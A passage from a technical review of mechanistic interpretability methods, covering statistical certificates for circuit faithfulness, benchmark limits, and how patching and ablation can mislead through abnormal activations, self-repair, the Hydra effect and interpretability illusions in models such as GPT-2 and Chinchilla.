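Y_t is the score on test t, and λ_t is a bet fixed before that score is known. If m is the true average, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any m for which the money grows twentyfold. On the two-name task in GPT-2, this reduced the half-width of the confidence interval after 2,000 tests from 0.070 to about 0.005.

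CIF also lets a researcher concentrate on suspected failures without biasing the average. Some tests come from the original distribution and the rest from a distribution aimed at failures, and each result gets a weight that corrects for how often its intervention was chosen. This helps find failures, but it can slow down confirming a high score. For one simplified digit classifier, confirming a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 131 tests with this sampling and 64 without it.

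#### What the certificates cover

The GPT-2 experiment restored a circuit's reference values in a counterfactual run and measured the share of the logit difference that returned, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972 for five circuits of 3 to 13 heads. The betting method needed only 102–118 tests per circuit to certify a recovery of at least 0.90.

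The certificate is valid for this average, but it is weak evidence of which circuit is right. Three name movers alone recovered 0.964, although the model also needs heads that detect which name repeats. Restoring the name movers brings back signals they computed from the reference prompt, so the test doesn't check how they obtained those signals. The cut-off at 1 also hides overshooting.

Changing the interventions can change whether a simplified network is certified. In the digit experiments, CIF compared a network with simplified versions of it while swapping some of their internal values for values from another image. Several simplified networks were certified for a fidelity of 0.90 when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but none were when the chance was 50%. The choice of output measure made no detectable difference at swap rates up to 20%, but at 50% two measures gave fidelities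 of 0.674 and 0.578, with intervals that didn't overlap.

Certifying the best circuit after searching through many requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% error among all the candidates, which widens every interval. CIF also evaluates only the circuit it is given, so it doesn't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to a different circuit.

### Certificates for stable circuits

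*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a discovered circuit would stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset behind it. The method uses *randomised smoothing*, which here means repeating the discovery procedure on many copies of the dataset, each with examples randomly deleted, and relying on results that recur. It decides on each component separately and abstains when the evidence for including or excluding it is too weak. According to the paper, the resulting circuits were smaller, reproduced more of the behaviour by themselves and worked better on unfamiliar data.

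The guarantee is about stability on a particular dataset, under edits up to a stated limit. A method that makes the same mistake every time can still be certified. If every example is a copy of the pair used above for the four-path network, noising either input node changes nothing, so each input node scores zero in every subset of the data and a circuit that omitted both would be perfectly stable.

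Zhang and Wang offer another kind of guarantee, for gradient estimates of patching effects. They correct the estimates flagged by their reliability score and prove a limit on the error in the sum of all the single-component effects. Even within that limit, two components with similar scores can swap ranks. The limit also depends on how quickly the network's curvature changes, which they had to estimate from three points along each patch. With these estimates, the basic error limit held for 95% of the tested combinations of component and prompt in Gemma-2-2B but only 82% in GPT-2, so in practice it works as a warning sign rather than a guarantee.

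### What a benchmark can settle

*MIB* computes faithfulness scores by replacing everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values. These scores can show which method's circuits best preserve the chosen logit difference under that replacement, and the hidden prompts test whether the result carries over to new examples. Neither can show that this replacement is the right way to switch off the rest of the model.

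The choice also favors methods that use the same replacement to find their circuits. EAP had a lower CMD with counterfactual ablation than with mean ablation in all eleven combinations of language model and task. *MIB* describes this as expected, because counterfactual ablation is closer to the way the benchmark evaluates circuits. EAP did better with mean ablation on the network with a planted circuit, where the benchmark checks edges against that known circuit.

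| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs ranked first overall on the language models, but here it ranks below both versions of EAP. One small network is too little evidence to overturn the ranking on the language models, especially as the planted circuit depends on the interventions used in training. Still, the result shows that a method can rank differently on faithfulness tests than it does when the correct edges are known.

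The benchmark also tests sets of edges, whereas a path score usually describes one path. By definition, exact patching gives the correct effect of replacing each edge alone, but it can still select a poor set because the edges interact. A method's rank therefore doesn't prove whether its individual scores are right or wrong. Someone who wants a score to predict the effect of patching one path should compare it with the measured effect, as Zhang and Wang do for single components.

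## Experiments on whether the intervention disturbs the network

To score a path by patching or ablation, an analyst changes the network and records the effect on the output. Every causal claim compares what happened with something that did not, so changing the network is not a fault in itself, despite the common objection that the score then describes the altered network rather than the one that made the prediction. The change is a problem if it makes the network work differently. Replaced values may put the network in a state that no input produces, later layers may compensate for the missing part, or the new signal may reach the output by a route that is normally inactive.

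### Activations that no input produces

Patching can create an abnormal state even when every replacement value comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of √2 from the centre. The only convex regions that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. This shape requires that any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the others, which is unlikely for neurons that share inputs.

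To see how common abnormal states are in language models, Grant and colleagues compared altered activations with natural ones using the *Earth Mover's Distance* (EMD). This pairs up the two sets of activations as cheaply as possible and takes the average distance between partners:

EMD = min over pairings of the average distance between paired activations

The baseline is the EMD between two sets of natural activations. They tested three interventions:

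- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features
- swapping part of an activation between two inputs along directions that a method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS) has learned

All three interventions moved activations further than the baseline did. The experiments show that the problem is common, but they don't show how badly it affects path scores, because they did not include path patching or ablating whole components.

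Some abnormal states are harmless. If h is an activation, v is the abnormal part of a change and W is the next layer's weight matrix, then v has no effect when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. A change can also alter a middle layer without altering the final output. Grant and colleagues stress that this is harmless for a claim about the output but not for a claim about what the middle layer does.

The paper's example of a harmful case is a network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative. The network answers "A" if the sum of the units' outputs is above zero. The analyst takes activations from class B inputs and adds the average difference between class A and class B activations.

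| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class-A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class-A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class-B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class-B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class-B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts change the answer to "A", but the first works through unit 3, which is inactive on every real input. The change in answer alone therefore may not show that the added vector carries the class.

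As a check, Grant and colleagues move the shifted activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations. The answer is then no longer "A", and they conclude that the abnormal state caused the original change. The example supports this less well than they suggest, because the nearest point for both shifts is the average of the two class-A activations, where all three units are zero. The second shift therefore also fails the check, even though it worked through unit 1, as the first class-A input does. An average of natural activations can be a state that the network doesn't handle normally.

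An abnormal state can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first shifted activation produces "A" when a separate context signal is weak, but produces a third answer, "C", when that signal exceeds 0.75. With natural activations, the network can produce "C" only when the signal exceeds 1.25. An experiment that tested only weak signals would miss this difference.

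Their remedy applies to subspaces (sets of directions in activation space) learned by a method such as DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the properties the swap should produce, and during training they penalise the distance between the altered activations and that average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the EMD without lowering accuracy. In a small synthetic classifier, training with the penalty alone gave an EMD of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and the learned directions worked better on unfamiliar classes.

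Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden route may still be active even when activations stay closer to natural ones. The remedy also requires a trainable component, which path patching lacks because it replaces signals on fixed edges. An analyst can therefore use the distance measurement but not the training method.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

The usual forms of ablation differ in how far they move a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. If a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then replacing a with v gives a *dose* of

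λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its original value and −1 if it takes its partner's value. The neuron loses the signal that distinguishes the two statements only at a dose of 0, where its value is halfway between the original and the partner's.

For example, suppose the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.2 and a randomly chosen input gives it a value of 1.5.

| Replacement value | Dose if a = 3 and a′ = 1 | Dose if a = 2.1 and a′ = 1.9 |
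|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −20 |
| Mean (2.2) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Resampled (1.5) | −0.5 | −5 |

Zero ablation reverses and doubles the signal in the first pair, and it doesn't remove the signal in the second pair either. Mean ablation nearly removes the signal in the first pair but doubles it in the second. The experimenter chooses the ablation method but not the size of the intervention, which depends on the data.

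A large dose can come from a normal activation. In the second pair, the resampled value of 1.5 gives a dose of −5, but the neuron takes that value on a real input. The dose scale measures how much of the signal under study the replacement adds or removes, while EMD measures how unusual the resulting activations are.

Replacement values can also change the size of the whole residual stream. A transformer normalises the stream before computing its logits, dividing it by a factor proportional to its size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this factor for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Ablating the head made the factor smaller on 91% of these tokens with resampled values, 99% with mean values and 100% with zeros. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the logit of the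 right answer, even though the head had contributed positively to that logit.

Resampling therefore usually disturbs the network least of the three, and Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation. But the measured effect can depend on which value is resampled. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements.

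### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They studied a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token:

- The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit, with all other layers and the normalisation factor held at their original values.
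- The *total effect* is the change in the logit when the layer's output comes from another prompt and all later layers run normally.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm the later layers that use its output. On most prompts and in most layers it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation, and added up the changes:

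compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the preferred token's logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

At layer 23 of 32, where the response was most predictable, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation there came from MLP layers, so it arose because those layers had less to subtract, not because attention layers grew in importance.

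DeepMind trained this model without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was the reason for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues say that their result disproves this. The result does show that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still encourage self-repair in models trained with it.

Their experiments removed whole attention layers on factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They defined

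self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An analyst therefore can't correct ablation scores by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

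#### Repair by normalisation

Some of this repair happens even when no later component responds. If ablation reduces the normalisation factor from S to S′, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The 2% change in scale makes this drop 38% smaller than the head's contribution.

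Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication, because they had to cap the share for each token between 0 and 100% to exclude extreme values. (Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

A few neurons account for much of the remaining repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair, out of 11,008 in its layer, offset at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons do this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

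### A reaction or a standing balance

The term "self-repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage, but some components may always oppose others, with ablation only removing what they were opposing. Rushing and Nanda's study included such neurons. However, complete removal alone can't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to the signal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu therefore varied the dose. They found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carry about half of the model's preference for "true" or "false", changed those neurons step by step, and measured the contribution of later components. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contributions instead followed a straight line:

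contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 0 and γ is −2, the component lowers the preference for the right answer by 2 in the normal network. It has no effect when the signal is removed, and raises the preference by 2 when the signal is reversed.

Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the altered neurons. The fitted lines also predicted responses at doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. In the two-name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were opposing heads.

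Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's evidence is narrower than their conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation. They selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and tested them mainly on one-word verdicts. Their method also makes the altered neurons' difference between the two statements proportional to λ, so any later component that responds to them roughly linearly will produce a straight line. The result counts against a sudden switch, at least for these components.

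They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because removing a head shrinks the residual stream, and giving a neuron its opposite value doesn't necessarily do that.

Opposition between layers is also common when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two is about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%.

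Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer in these models therefore also removes part of the next layer's opposing correction, so the network can compensate without a dedicated backup. But the pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the compensation in the two-name circuit.

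### Why compensation makes path scores too small

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of compensation. Component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N, which depends on P, subtracts 0.7. The effect of removing P depends on which paths the analyst changes.

| What the analyst removes | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| P on all paths | 0.3 |
| P → output only | 1 |
| P → N → output only | −0.7 |

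Patching only the direct path gives the full contribution of 1, because N still receives the original signal. The score is too small when the analyst patches an edge into P and lets everything after it run normally, because N stops subtracting when P changes and the output falls by only 0.3. ACDC and the path patching of Wang and colleagues both let the network run normally after the patched connection, so later compensation can hide part of a path's contribution.

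The score of 0.3 correctly predicts the effect of removing the signal, but it understates what the path through P contributes while the network is intact. Reporting the direct path and the path through N separately gives both values. The direct score can still be too small if normalisation changes, so Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor or using path patching.

A backup component can compensate for an ablated one even when the direct edge between them has little effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examined heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Selected backup heads contributed more to the answer when the experimenters ablated the retrieval heads completely, but barely changed when they removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the backup heads' inputs. An analyst who scored only the direct edge might conclude that the heads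 don't compensate for one another.

A network's ability to compensate for removed heads can also run out. In Pythia-410M, the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads one after another. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the predicted token did so less. By the tenth removal, that suppression was almost gone, so reducing it further could compensate for little more. The score from removing a head alone may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing it after several others.

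### Patching a direction that uses a dormant route

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected output for the wrong reason. The best-known case concerns *subspace patching*, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions. For a single direction v of length 1, with h_r the activation on the reference input and h_c the activation on the counterfactual input, the new activation is

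h_new = h_r + (v · h_c − v · h_r) v

A small network shows what can go wrong. It turns an input x into three hidden values and then an output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output does not depend on h₁, although h₁ tracks x perfectly. The output would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always zero. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The reference input is x = 1, the counterfactual input is x = 0, and the analyst patches the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

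| What the analyst patches | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction v | ½ | −½ | 1 | 0 |

On real inputs, v varies only because h₁ does, and h₁ doesn't affect the output. Patching v converts part of this variation into a change in h₂, which affects the output but never varies on real inputs. The patched output is y = 0, the same as on the counterfactual input, so v appears to carry x, even though the real path through h₃ still carries its original value.

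Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They show that it also applies to subspaces with more than one dimension and report it on the two-name task. The concern is greatest for methods such as DAS, which search for any directions that produce the desired output and so can find ones that work through a dormant route.

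Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, disagree with this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

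Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu still described the claim as contested in 2026. The dispute is more about what follows from the possibility than about the possibility itself. A direction may combine an ignored part with a dormant part and still be a useful description of the network. Whether a part counts as dormant also depends on the inputs, since a part that never varies across two-name prompts may vary in other text. Grant and colleagues suggest making the disagreement more concrete by looking for abnormal activations, since any change along a direction that never varies naturally is abnormal by definition. In the example, no input produces h₂ = −½.

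Path patching replaces the whole signal on an edge, so the analyst has no direction to choose. It can still mislead in a similar way, as another example from Grant and colleagues shows. A network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input and always cancel. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, while another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Replacing only h₂ in the first run gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, exactly the second input's output, although h₃ and h₄ normally determine the answer. Patching h₁ and h₂ together returns y to 1 and exposes the mistake. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but the digit classifier had a neuron whose positive and negative paths nearly cancelled.

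### Checks on an intervention

The analyst should take replacement values from an input that matches the reference in everything except the property under study, because this limits how far the patch can shift the network's activations. The analyst should also measure how far the patched activations lie from natural ones, both at the patched component and in later layers, and compare that with the distance between natural samples. A second type of counterfactual input helps reveal components that don't show up when the prompts are very similar.

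Running the experiment with both noising and denoising shows whether the score depends on the state of the rest of the network, but a completely dormant backup has no effect in either test.

Finding such backups requires removing components in groups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers together with the eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

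Gong and colleagues search for backups by ablating each candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen group S:

growth = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S present

The size accounts for changes to the whole output distribution. The paper proves that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can look identical until S is removed. Its method needs only two extra runs per candidate, rather than a test of every combination.

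Ranking heads by growth identified the eight documented backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The comparison favours the growth ranking, because Wang and colleagues had chosen those eight heads by their effects after ablating the same three name movers. In an experiment less open to this objection, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the heads selected by their method at their original outputs, so those heads could not respond. The preference for the right name then fell sharply, which is direct evidence that the heads' response had been supporting it.

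A placebo patch, like the one in the study of written reasoning, is another useful check, but a random placebo may do much more or less damage than the real patch. Gong and colleagues reduced this mismatch by selecting, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, harm to the task and effect on the output distribution. Removing these sets instead of the name movers identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The same design would suit a path score, using placebo paths that start at a similar depth to the real path and change the output by a similar amount.
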